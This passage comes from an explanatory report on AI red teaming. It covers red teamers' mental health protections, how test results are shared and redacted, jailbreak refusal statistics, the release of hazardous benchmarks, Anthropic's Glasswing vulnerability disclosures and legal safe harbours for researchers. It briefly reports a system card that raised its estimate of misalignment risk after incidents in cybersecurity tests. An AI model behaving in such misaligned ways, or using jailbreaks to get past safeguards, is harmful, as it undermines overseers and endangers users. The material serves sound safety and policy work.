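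Technical readers may also have worries that people who read abusive material don't. An expert who marks a dangerous answer as harmless could later learn that somebody used it, and failing to prevent harm is a recognised cause of moral injury. An expert who finds a working method must also keep it secret. The international moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. This may be because distressed people talk less, but if silence itself does harm, the experts reading the company's two sealed answers could be at particular risk, because they may not be able to discuss them even with a therapist.

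## Protecting the people who do the work

Employers use many measures to protect people who create or read harmful material, but researchers have tested few of them on red teamers. Gauthier and colleagues recommend giving red teamers the same protections as content moderators. Pendse and colleagues also borrow measures from actors, therapists and conflict photographers, because red teamers play roles, think through possible harms and document what they see.

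Borrowed methods don't always work. For example, Pendse and colleagues suggest imagining bulletproof glass, but *No evidence of protection* found that this didn't protect moderators.

*Best practices for supporting researchers’ mental health in emotionally demanding research*, by Quinton, Shepherd and colleagues, reports interviews with 26 researchers who study subjects such as child sexual abuse, palliative care and international security. Most had published guidance on protecting researchers or led groups concerned with it, so the interviews are a good source of expert advice, but they don't test whether the advice works.

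The table lists the main measures in the order a worker meets them.

| Measure | Who has to provide it | Best support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest job description | The employer, with details from the company that ordered the test | Workers' accounts |
| Informed consent | The test lead | Custom in research ethics |
| Choice of topics, refusal without penalty | The employer and its client | Indirect comparisons between groups of testers |
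| Training | The employer | Studies without a comparison group |
| Exposure limits | Whoever sets the deadline | Surveys that link daily exposure with distress |
| Pairing and rotation | The test lead | Analogy with social work |
| Breaks | The employer, as paid time | Custom, plus an experiment on one activity |
| Stepping out of a role | The test lead, who sets aside time for it | Analogy with acting |
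| Peer support | The employer, which pays the peers | Surveys |
| Clinical care | Independent clinicians, at the employer's expense | Trials of treatment for PTSD |
| Support after leaving | The employer and its client | Cases of lasting illness |

### Before the first session

A participant in Zhang and colleagues' workshops said their team was advertising a job with an "absurdly vague" description. An honest description of the reviewer's job in the running example might say: "You will read about 900 abusive texts over two weeks, for up to four hours a week. You will not review images."

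*The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)* describes the 67-item questionnaire that underlies TaskUs's applicant screening. Its developers tested it in the Philippines and call the study preliminary, so a good score is no reason to give someone less support. US disability law also restricts the medical questions employers can ask before making a job offer.

Researchers should give informed consent to specific kinds of material, and the test lead should ask for consent again if a text-only test adds images. One of Quinton's interviewees suggested that researchers meet the counselling service before they start, so that they already know whom to call.

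Consent means little if refusing costs someone their pay. A tester should be able to drop a topic without giving a reason. Sometimes changing the format of the material is enough. For example, one of Quinton's interviewees studies difficult subjects but avoids images and, where possible, audio.

The lead also has to watch who takes over the work that others refuse. Ren and colleagues found that male red teamers who voiced discomfort were reassigned or left. One tester said managers had replaced them with women, who gradually took over all the testing for pornographic content. A manager had said this kind of work could affect the men's physical health. If nobody else wants to test a topic, the company should shrink or drop that part of the test.

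Conflict photographers prepare by asking colleagues what similar material was like and imagining themselves coping well with it. They also write down their early signs of stress, such as drinking more, crying easily, doubting the purpose of the work or feeling sick. Several of Quinton's interviewees use similar written plans, and one reviews them with students every six months. A test lasting a few weeks needs weekly reviews.

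Longer programmes teach coping skills. TaskUs gives moderators paid time for its resilience sessions, and Savio and colleagues report attendance of 80–90%. Spence and DeMarco found less distress among moderators who tackled problems directly and more among those who avoided them. But this may partly reflect working conditions, since moderators can tackle a problem more easily if their manager lets them change something. One of Quinton's interviewees disliked resilience training for putting the burden on the individual, and wanted line managers trained instead.

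### Limiting and sharing the exposure

The link that Spence and DeMarco found between exposure and distress came almost entirely from daily exposure. Moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly had about the same average distress as those who saw it less often. This partly supports limiting the work to a few days a week, although the survey didn't separate number of days from total hours. One of Quinton's interviewees has staff work on difficult data only two days a week.

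A limit on this work fails if the schedule exceeds it. A red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that the team they worked on allowed a certain number of sessions a week but was "always overbooked". Whoever sets the release date therefore has to accept that reaching the limit will delay the test or make it smaller.

Rotation spreads exposure among more people without reducing the total. Forty hours of reviewing could mean 20 hours each for two people or four hours each for ten. Spreading the hours is better if harm rises steeply with exposure, but it could be worse if a single bad image can injure a vulnerable person. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Pendse and colleagues give a different reason for rotation, drawn from research on social workers, who may be less prone to compassion fatigue when their cases vary.

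Rotating reviewers conflicts with security when the material is dangerous to know, because more people see it. The company can share its 900 abusive texts among several reviewers, but it should restrict the most hazardous technical answers to two experts and limit their hours instead.

Working in pairs gives a tester someone who can notice trouble and suggest stopping. If both people watch the screen, though, a two-hour session becomes four person-hours of exposure, so the partner can sit nearby and do harmless work instead.

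*Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* recommends regular breaks and no overtime. What people do in a break may also matter. Savio and colleagues describe a study in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and the experienced ones reported more stress afterward. Pendse and colleagues suggest showing red teamers pleasant things made with AI, but given that result, this should be optional.

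There is better evidence for playing Tetris. In a 2009 laboratory experiment by Emily Holmes and colleagues, people who played Tetris half an hour after watching a distressing film had fewer flashbacks over the next week than those who didn't. One red teamer in Zhang's study already played the game after seeing a disturbing image.

The following week is illustrative. No study has established that four hours is safe.

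| Day | Hours with harmful material | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | Set up automated runs; 15-minute check-in with the lead |
| Tuesday | 2, in separate one-hour sessions | 30 minutes away from the screen after each session; harmless work |
| Wednesday | 0 | Analyse scores; paid meeting with peers |
| Thursday | 2, in separate one-hour sessions | As on Tuesday |
| Friday | 0 | Write the report; training or career development |

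Writing abusive prompts counts towards the four hours. At this pace, one reviewer would need two weeks to read all 900 texts. If the company can't wait, it can use a second reviewer or a smaller random sample.

### Stepping out of a role

Some actors have had their characters' nightmares or confused a character's thoughts with their own. To prevent this, actors "de-role" by following a routine after a performance to separate themselves from the part. They may think of the character as another person or move to a different room.

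Pendse and colleagues adapt this for red teamers, many of whom work from home. A tester could attack the model from a separate computer profile under an alias, then log out and use a different chat program for ordinary conversation. This costs almost nothing, but no trial has shown that it protects red teamers.

Actors meet to talk about how it felt to play their parts. A red team could do the same after a successful attack, so that a tester who feels ashamed learns that others do too. Theatre teachers call this debriefing, but it differs from the psychological debriefing that some employers offer after a traumatic event.

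### Debriefing after a traumatic event

Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed the best-known form of psychological debriefing in the 1980s for emergency crews. It aims to prevent PTSD by having a group meet for one to three hours, usually within three days of a traumatic event, to discuss what happened and how they reacted.

Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* reviewed 15 randomised trials of single-session debriefing and found no benefit for PTSD, depression or anxiety. In one trial, people who had been debriefed had about 2.5 times the odds of having PTSD a year later. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* offers a possible explanation: most people recover naturally, and going back over the event may interfere with that.

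*Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) reports several objections to the Cochrane review. In the two trials that found harm, the debriefed people had worse injuries to begin with, and accounting for this removed most or all of the apparent harm. Some sessions lasted under an hour or had poorly trained leaders. The participants were individual victims of events such as burns and road accidents, whereas Mitchell designed the method for teams of workers.

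Stileman and Jones pooled studies of debriefing after trauma at work. In studies with a comparison group, debriefed workers had slightly fewer symptoms, by 0.11 standard deviations, but the true effect could have been anything from a small benefit to a slight harm. Single-session debriefing alone showed a small, statistically significant benefit, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons. Small studies that found no effect also seemed to be missing from the published literature.

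One trial in the analysis randomly assigned 52 researchers who study violence, whose work resembles that of red teamers. The group offered several debriefings ended up with more PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, by about 0.6 standard deviations, although with so few people the true difference could be close to zero.

This evidence gives employers no good reason to make anyone attend debriefing, though it doesn't prove that debriefing harms workers. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against offering psychological debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD, according to Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for doctors.

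NICE's *Recommendations* suggest "active monitoring" for people with mild symptoms in the first month, with a follow-up contact within that month. Its support for monitoring is weak, since NICE acknowledges in *Rationale and impact* that no treatment has consistently prevented PTSD in people with mild symptoms. For adults with clinically important symptoms, NICE recommends offering individual trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, typically in 8 to 12 sessions. It advises against giving adults drugs to prevent PTSD.

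If the reviewer who opened the apparent CSAM image is shaken, the named person should let them stop work for the day on full pay, tell them how to reach a clinician, and ask again within a month how they are. Nobody should make them describe the image to a group, but they can talk to a colleague about how they feel if they want to.

The debriefing trials are a reason to test resilience training too, since debriefing also seemed obviously helpful until researchers tested it. Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny moderators the TaskUs programme for the sake of a comparison group, but TaskUs could avoid this problem by randomly assigning moderators to different versions of the programme.

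### Colleagues, clinicians and former staff

Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress, while those who used mental health services did not. Distressed people are more likely to seek help, so this doesn't show that the services fail. In Spence and DeMarco's later survey, people who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. About 61% of moderators said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health.

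An employer can pay current and former red teamers to act as peer supporters. NICE advises that people with mental health training lead peer support groups for people with PTSD. Peers should talk mainly about their reactions, because retelling the content exposes the listener to it. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that the effect of seeking comfort from family at home was "second-hand smoke".

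Clinical support has to be confidential, or people will hold back. Nearly a third of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's study had at least some concern about confidentiality, and they reported more distress than the others. An outside clinic that sends the employer only a bill for the total number of sessions would help. Some moderators also avoid counsellors because they fear traumatising them, so counsellors should know in advance what the work involves.

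Quinton's interviewees found general employee assistance programmes less useful than regular sessions with a psychologist who knew their research. They wanted these sessions to begin when the project did and to be paid for from its budget. An assistance programme that covers only six sessions would fall short of the 8 to 12 that NICE describes.

Support should continue after the job ends because symptoms can last or go unrecognised for a long time, as the Kenyan diagnoses suggest. A contract could guarantee a full course of treatment to anyone who asks within two years of leaving. The two-year limit would be a judgment, since no study has compared different periods. One of Quinton's interviewees also recommends an exit interview about what went well and what should change.

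Zhang and colleagues combine many of these ideas in eight recommendations:

- tell recruits how the content may affect them;
- keep training people after they start;
- let workers adjust their tools to their own sensitivities;
- act on their feedback about the tools;
- offer flexible wellbeing support;
- help colleagues form strong relationships;
- show people the good their work does;
- create proper career paths.

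Discussions with 14 workers tested whether the recommendations seemed sensible, but not whether they reduced distress. One worker said that a career event would take time from their assigned "production hours", so they would probably skip it. Managers therefore have to lower production targets when they offer support.

### What companies promise and what contractors report

OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red teaming refers to "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent". Anthropic let the testers in its 2022 study choose their topics and measured their wellbeing. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says that testers need mental health support and the ability to disengage. Google promised data workers at least a local living wage in its 2023 report on its first Gemini models.

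Meta's most specific commitments came from the lawsuit that Facebook settled in 2020. They included weekly individual sessions with a licensed counsellor and monthly group sessions, but covered US content moderators, not red teamers. In 2024 four of Meta's red teamers asked the audience at a hacker conference to be kind to their red teams.

Some contract workers describe much worse conditions. In September 2025 The Guardian reported on people who rated Gemini's answers through the contractor GlobalLogic. One had taken a job as a writer but was given violent and sexual material to review. She said she received no warning, consent form or mental health support, and had about ten minutes for each task. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. One person's account can't show how common this is, but it shows that the protections an AI company promises may not reach the people who do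 the work.

Moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025. They demand, among other things, limits on daily exposure, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages and mental health support that continues after the job. These demands overlap heavily with what researchers recommend. The unions also want the right to bargain collectively, which would give workers a way to enforce the other demands.

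Outsourcing weakens protection because the AI company chooses the material and the deadline while a supplier employs the worker. One contractor told Zhang and colleagues that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors". Pendse and colleagues cite a moderator who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist. The AI company should write exposure limits and clinical care into its contract and pay for them separately, so that a supplier can't win the work by cutting them.

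Workers paid a piece rate lose money when they take breaks or read carefully. Someone who earns 20 cents per text and reads two a minute makes $24 an hour, so a 15-minute break costs them $6. Paying by the hour removes the direct penalty, but a daily quota can bring it back.

### Confidentiality agreements

Companies have good reasons to keep attack methods secret, but a broad agreement can make a tester afraid to tell anyone that the work is making them ill. It also makes it harder for workers to compare conditions. Pendse and colleagues point out that many agreements may not cover feelings at all. A frightened worker shouldn't have to interpret the contract, so it should say this explicitly:

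> You may talk to colleagues, health professionals, lawyers, unions and regulators about your working conditions, the general kind of material you handle and how it affects you. This permission does not cover attack methods, dangerous technical details or information that identifies victims.

This wording is illustrative, and a lawyer should adapt it to local law. Conversations with a clinician may need a further exception. Trauma-focused therapy involves working through memories, so a patient who can mention only "upsetting content" may not receive full treatment. Patients can usually describe what they saw and felt without explaining how to repeat the attack.

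Before the experts read the two sealed technical answers, the company should find them a clinician with suitable clearance. If a government agency handles the answers, the agency should find the clinician.

### The employer's legal duty

In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable", as Stileman and Jones note. This duty covers mental health. The Act also requires employers to protect other people their work puts at risk, which can include contractors. Regulations from 1999 require employers to assess risks and reduce them at their source where they can. A company that offers counselling but makes no effort to reduce unnecessary exposure is therefore unlikely to have done enough.

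Australian law is more explicit. The model safety law that most Australian states and territories have adopted defines health as both physical and psychological, and counts contractors and agency staff as workers. Its regulations require businesses to manage psychological hazards, taking into account how long, how often and how severely people are exposed. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, lists traumatic material as one such hazard. An AI company and its supplier can both owe this duty, and neither can use a contract to avoid it.

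The company in the running example is American, and the main US federal safety duty is narrower, covering recognised hazards likely to cause "death or serious physical harm". State law may offer more protection, but a US company would do better to adopt the Australian standard than to rely on the federal minimum.

### Signs that a programme is failing

Everyone in Zhang's survey had access to professional support, but 19 of the 67 hadn't used it, including four of the nine red teamers. Some people don't need counselling, while others may not trust it or have time for it. Asking people anonymously why they don't use it is more useful than tracking attendance alone, and contractors should be asked too.

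Falling label quality can mean that reviewers are tired or have grown numb. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgment. The lead can check whether second readers disagree more often with labels made late in a session or after several weeks of reviewing. A small rise, such as from nine disagreements in 90 texts to 13, could easily be chance. A reviewer who starts to label serious threats as mild may need time away from the material rather than a warning about performance.

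Sick leave and early exits are hard to interpret in a small team. If one person out of six resigns, the team loses 17% of its members, but the resignation may have nothing to do with the work. The company should combine data from several projects, count contractors whose contracts ended early, and have someone outside the team hold the exit interviews. Managers should see only group totals, to protect people's health information.

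If several of these signs worsen together, the lead should cut exposure hours straight away and investigate afterwards. Proof could take months in a team of six, while running a smaller test only makes the results somewhat less precise.

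## Sharing and publishing test results

Once the labelling is done, other people ask for the results, but few of them need the harmful output itself. The company's engineers want to repair the model, rivals may want to check their own models for the same weakness, and customers want to know whether the product is safe.

### What each recipient needs

The engineers need the most detail because they have to repeat the attack. They get the exact prompts and settings, with full transcripts of the abusive texts. For the technical answers, the prompts and scores are usually enough for them, and only the few people named to read the answers can see them.

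Another company with the same flaw needs only the attack prompt, because its testers can use it to get the harmful answer from their own model. Rivals already have a channel for this kind of exchange. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to share information about attempts to copy their models. However, they share a stronger commercial interest in stopping copycats than in helping a competitor fix its chatbot.

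A regulator mainly has to check that the company's account is true. It can do this by opening a random sample of the files in the company's own viewer, so that no file leaves the store. The regulator should draw the sample itself, because the company could otherwise pick the mildest cases.

Outside researchers who want to repeat or extend work involving hazardous material can use a controlled system. They upload a new grader, the company's server runs it on the stored answers, and the system releases only the scores.

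| Recipient | The 900 abusive texts | The 80 technical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who repair the model | Full transcripts | Prompts and scores |
| Another company with the same flaw | The attack, with a redacted example | The attack, sent securely to one named person |
| Regulator | Test plan, failure rates, a sample viewed on site | The same, with cleared staff for the sealed answers |
| Outside researchers | Redacted transcripts | Controlled system |
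| Public | Failure rate, description, what the company changed | Failure rate and broad topic |

With any of these, the company can also publish a hash of its results file on the day the test ends. An auditor who sees the file a year later can then recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file. The company should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents of a short, predictable file, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

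The company can't share the two images of an apparent child, or the prompts behind them, as research data in any form. Even a blurred or cropped copy may be illegal. The company can publish that its test unexpectedly produced two such images and that it reported them.

### How to present harmful text

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) was the first general guidance on the subject for language researchers. It distinguishes harmful text that researchers seek, as in a study of hate speech, from harmful text they come across during other work. It also identifies three groups at risk: the people the text describes, the people who work with it, and the people who read the published paper.

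For publication, they recommend four techniques, partly borrowed from journalism:

- **Preview.** Put a visible warning at least a page before the first example, and keep examples off the first page.
- **Distance.** Make it obvious that the authors didn't write the example, for instance with grey type or a watermark. Replace slurs and group names with placeholders.
- **Disclaim.** Print the correct information beside a false claim.
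- **Respect.** Remove names and account handles, and don't repeat a text's insulting terms for a group when describing it.

Kirk and colleagues' checklist, HARMCHECK, asks authors for a short statement on each technique and on how they protected the people who did the research. They also warn that publishing can expose researchers to abuse. After one paper on online misogyny, harassers published its authors' personal information and complained to their funders. Authors should therefore tell their employer before publication and remove private contact details from the web.

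The advice is based more on experience than on experiments. Kirk and colleagues knew that warnings might do some harm but judged that the benefits were probably greater. The later meta-analysis found that warnings don't reduce distress, so the best remaining reason for a preview is that it lets readers skip the page.

The guidance also predates the widespread use of chatbots and focuses on text that offends, misleads or demeans. A warning and grey type don't make a working poison recipe safer. Later practice has added protections against copying, such as canary strings and datasets that people must apply to download. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and better ways to pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

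### One sentence redacted three ways

Suppose the model wrote this about an invented town: "People from Northville are lazy idiots and nobody should hire them." The company could publish it in any of these forms.

| Method | Published version | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Masked letters | "People from Northville are l\*\*y i\*\*\*\*s and nobody should hire them." | Almost nothing, so it barely protects the reader or the town |
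| Placeholders | "People from [GROUP] are [INSULT] and nobody should hire them." | The target and the strength of the insult |
| Description | "An insult to a town's residents, with a call to deny them work." | The wording, so nobody can check the label or train a filter on it |

Placeholders suit most papers because the reader can still see how the sentence works. Numbering them keeps some of the information that plain placeholders remove. If [GROUP 7] always stands for the same group, a researcher can find out whether the model insults some groups more than others, while the list of names stays in the restricted store.

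Technical answers are much harder to redact. Deleting the quantities from a recipe leaves the order of the steps, which may be the valuable part. A reader could also ask another model to supply the missing quantities. The company should publish at most a description of the topic.

### What developers and researchers have released

Anthropic published nearly 39,000 red-team conversations with its 2022 paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Its researchers hoped that openness would help the field develop shared norms for this kind of testing. In the accompanying notes, Anthropic warns against training chatbots on the data, but anyone can download the files and do so anyway. The risk was easier to accept in 2022 because models contained far less knowledge than today's, whereas the same release from a 2026 model could include harmful instructions that work.

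*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, after the researchers removed those they considered too sensitive. The questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Anyone can run the test and check its answers, but it measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly, and a developer can accidentally train a model on public questions.

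The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Its creators kept the full set off the open web because the knowledge could help people do harm as well as good, and they shared it with selected developers. This also keeps the questions out of training data, but it prevents most outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Companies still use the test, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an evaluation based on it.

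System cards mostly give rates and judgements. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for an earlier model. Developers can also report unfavourable findings in a card without including any transcripts. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

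The four releases are less open when the material is more dangerous, which is sensible. But avoiding commercial embarrassment is also a reason to publish less, and a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which reason applied.

### Reproducibility against hazard

People who favour openness argue that nobody can check a result without seeing the material behind it. Because Wan and colleagues could read the answers in question, they discovered that a grader had mistaken refusals for harmful answers. Secrecy also isolates researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers who don't know what they may release often share findings only with close contacts, which makes the research harder to reproduce and delays public warnings.

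The case for withholding is that a published attack may work immediately on every model with the same weakness, and nobody can take it back. A few competent people can also check a result without the material being released to everyone.

Defenders of openness reply that attackers will find the same flaws anyway. Anthropic makes this argument about software bugs, since if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The argument is good where publication leads to a repair, but like Goldwasser's case for open research, it is weaker for biology than for computer security.

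Publishing a prompt also doesn't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the result. If the company updates the model, a prompt that worked before may fail for reasons outsiders can't determine. Longpre and colleagues list continued access to an unchanged version of the model among the things researchers need. For hazardous topics, providing that access inside a controlled system could therefore support better science than publishing transcripts online.

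The drawback of controlled access is that the company chooses its own critics. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programmes. A university or non-profit organisation could choose the researchers instead. For the company's 80 technical answers, it would be reasonable to have an independent team repeat the test on the frozen model and publish the failure rate it finds, while both sets of answers stay confidential. Redacted transcripts would be enough for the abusive texts, which don't justify so much trouble.

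### Reporting failure counts fairly

A count of failures needs to be reported with the number of attempts. In the Tech Coalition's example, 500 harmful outputs are a 50% failure rate if there were 1,000 attempts, but 0.005% if there were 10 million.

A rate can mislead too. A company could lower the rate by adding millions of easy prompts to its test, so it should also report how many of its attack methods succeeded at least once. Better attacks can raise the rate even if the model has improved. Suppose that last year the company made 5,000 attempts and got 150 abusive texts, or 3%, and this year it got 900 from 20,000, or 4.5%. The count is six times as high and the rate has risen by half. To find out whether the model got worse, the company has to test both years' models on both years' attacks.

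| Share of attempts that produced abuse | Last year's attacks | This year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 3% | 12% |
| This year's model | 1% | 4.5% |

In this hypothetical example, the new model's failure rate is over 60% lower than the old model's on both sets. Running all 20,000 new attacks on the old model would produce about 2,400 additional abusive texts, but running a random sample of 1,000 would produce only about 120 and still give a usable estimate.

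OpenAI's comparison of 91.5% with 59% has the right form because it tested both models on the same prompts. How much the comparison shows also depends on the number of prompts and how testers chose them. The margin of error on 91.5% would be about four percentage points with 200 prompts and about one with 2,000. If testers had chosen attacks that succeeded against the older model, the comparison would overstate the newer model's improvement.

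Small differences between high scores can hide large differences in failure rates. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests. That was 1.4 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6, so it failed nearly three times as often. Anthropic had also added one test category, split another and merged two more since earlier cards, so a score for the older model taken from an older card comes from a different test.

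The Tech Coalition says missing context should limit what readers conclude, especially when they compare companies. It adds that manual red teaming generally isn't meant to produce representative statistics, so a company should report manual and automated results separately. A fair summary of the automated part of a test might read:

> We made 20,000 automated attempts with 30 attack methods. Our grader flagged 900 texts as abusive (4.5%). After human checks, we estimate the true rate at about 5%, with a plausible range of 4% to 7%. These attempts were designed to provoke abuse, so the figure is not the rate ordinary users would see. Last year's attacks succeeded in 1% of attempts on this model and 3% on the previous one.

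### Does fear of bad numbers discourage testing?

The Tech Coalition argues that fixating on the number of failures may discourage thorough testing. It represents technology companies, which benefit when their results are interpreted leniently, and it does not measure how much testing has been lost. The concern is still plausible, because newspapers misread Amazon's reports of abuse images in training data as a count of AI-generated images, and a company that had searched less would have avoided those headlines.

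There is some evidence that thorough testing also earns companies credit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside rating of AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers.

Companies can also test thoroughly and publish little, so fear of bad numbers probably affects public reports more than the tests. That fear could reduce testing where a written finding creates legal exposure, since a company can't disclose or be sued over something it never looked for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a remedy modelled on other industries, in which companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

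### Flaws that only somebody else can fix

Some tests expose flaws in other people's software. Anthropic has used its models to look for such flaws since it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, and it publishes the results on a dashboard. By 2 November, it had found 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

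| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Coopersmith (2026) gives the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled.

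The dashboard also includes a ledger, which lets Anthropic prove that it had a finding without revealing it. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic writes the details of a flaw in a standard format and computes a hash of the document. It publishes only the hash and a date at first, adds the severity once it has told the maintainer, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then hash the full document and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't changed the document since the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real or serious. Outsiders can't verify the date listed with the hash, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first publication.

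*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, out of nearly 38,000 candidates, and calls this "a staggering failure". The comparison is harsh because most of those candidates had never reached a maintainer. The dashboard's own figure of 629 patches is also almost three times as high. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

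VulnCheck also noticed that entries marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug it had already listed in the ledger, so the increase shows that Anthropic was sending maintainers the same bug more than once. VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the bugs first, which Anthropic's definition doesn't support.

VulnCheck's evidence about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. This doesn't directly contradict the 94.2% of findings that outside firms confirmed, because the scanner sends maintainers findings that no person has reviewed. But it shows how much work can fall on recipients when a company leaves the checking to them. Anthropic's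 *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human checking is the bottleneck.

From January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. Anthropic argues that AI can now help write patches and that others increasingly rediscover the same bugs, although it gives no rediscovery rate. It will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

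Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are likely to find a flaw within weeks, but they are risky while maintainers still have thousands of reported flaws to patch, because publication would reveal flaws that attackers hadn't found. Anthropic reduces this risk by including a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends a project many reports.

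Independent researchers also have to wait for developers to fix the flaws they report. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately were still unfixed. A company whose tests may find flaws in other people's products should therefore plan to follow up on its reports, and measure its success by how many flaws are fixed rather than how many it reports.

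### When a company's terms forbid the test

Outside testers have to produce a harmful output before they can report it, and AI companies' terms of use generally forbid producing one. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can also end a researcher's unrelated work.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

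Here too, a criminal could pose as a researcher. The legal promise deals with this fairly well, because a court can examine the person's conduct afterwards. Account access is harder to handle, because the company has to decide within hours whether to block someone who is asking for bomb instructions. Approving researchers in advance helps, but it slows testing and favours people with institutional backing.

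*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a companion post by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, described company policies at the time. OpenAI had extended its legal protection to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its system but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. According to a summary of the findings by Stanford HAI, a university institute, none of seven leading developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

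The main addition since then is a standard promise from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson names no company that had adopted it by January 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, was choosing members for its own network of testers, some of whom worked as little as five to ten hours a year.

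A company's promise not to sue researchers doesn't stop it from suspending their accounts. In autumn 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*. One had been reverse engineering the software of Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental". Some researchers responded by switching to models they could run on their own computers. No company can suspend their access to these models, but using them teaches researchers nothing about the safeguards in the products most people use.

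A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. Legislatures haven't provided broader protection either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the policy group Disclose.io, found no safe harbour in any of ten state bills for security researchers who use AI in their work.

Until companies offer clearer protection, a tester should ask for written permission and a secure reporting channel before starting. The first report can leave out the harmful output and give the model version, the time, the request ID and a one-line description. The company can often use these details to find the exchange in its logs. If the company needs the prompt, the tester can send it through the secure channel.

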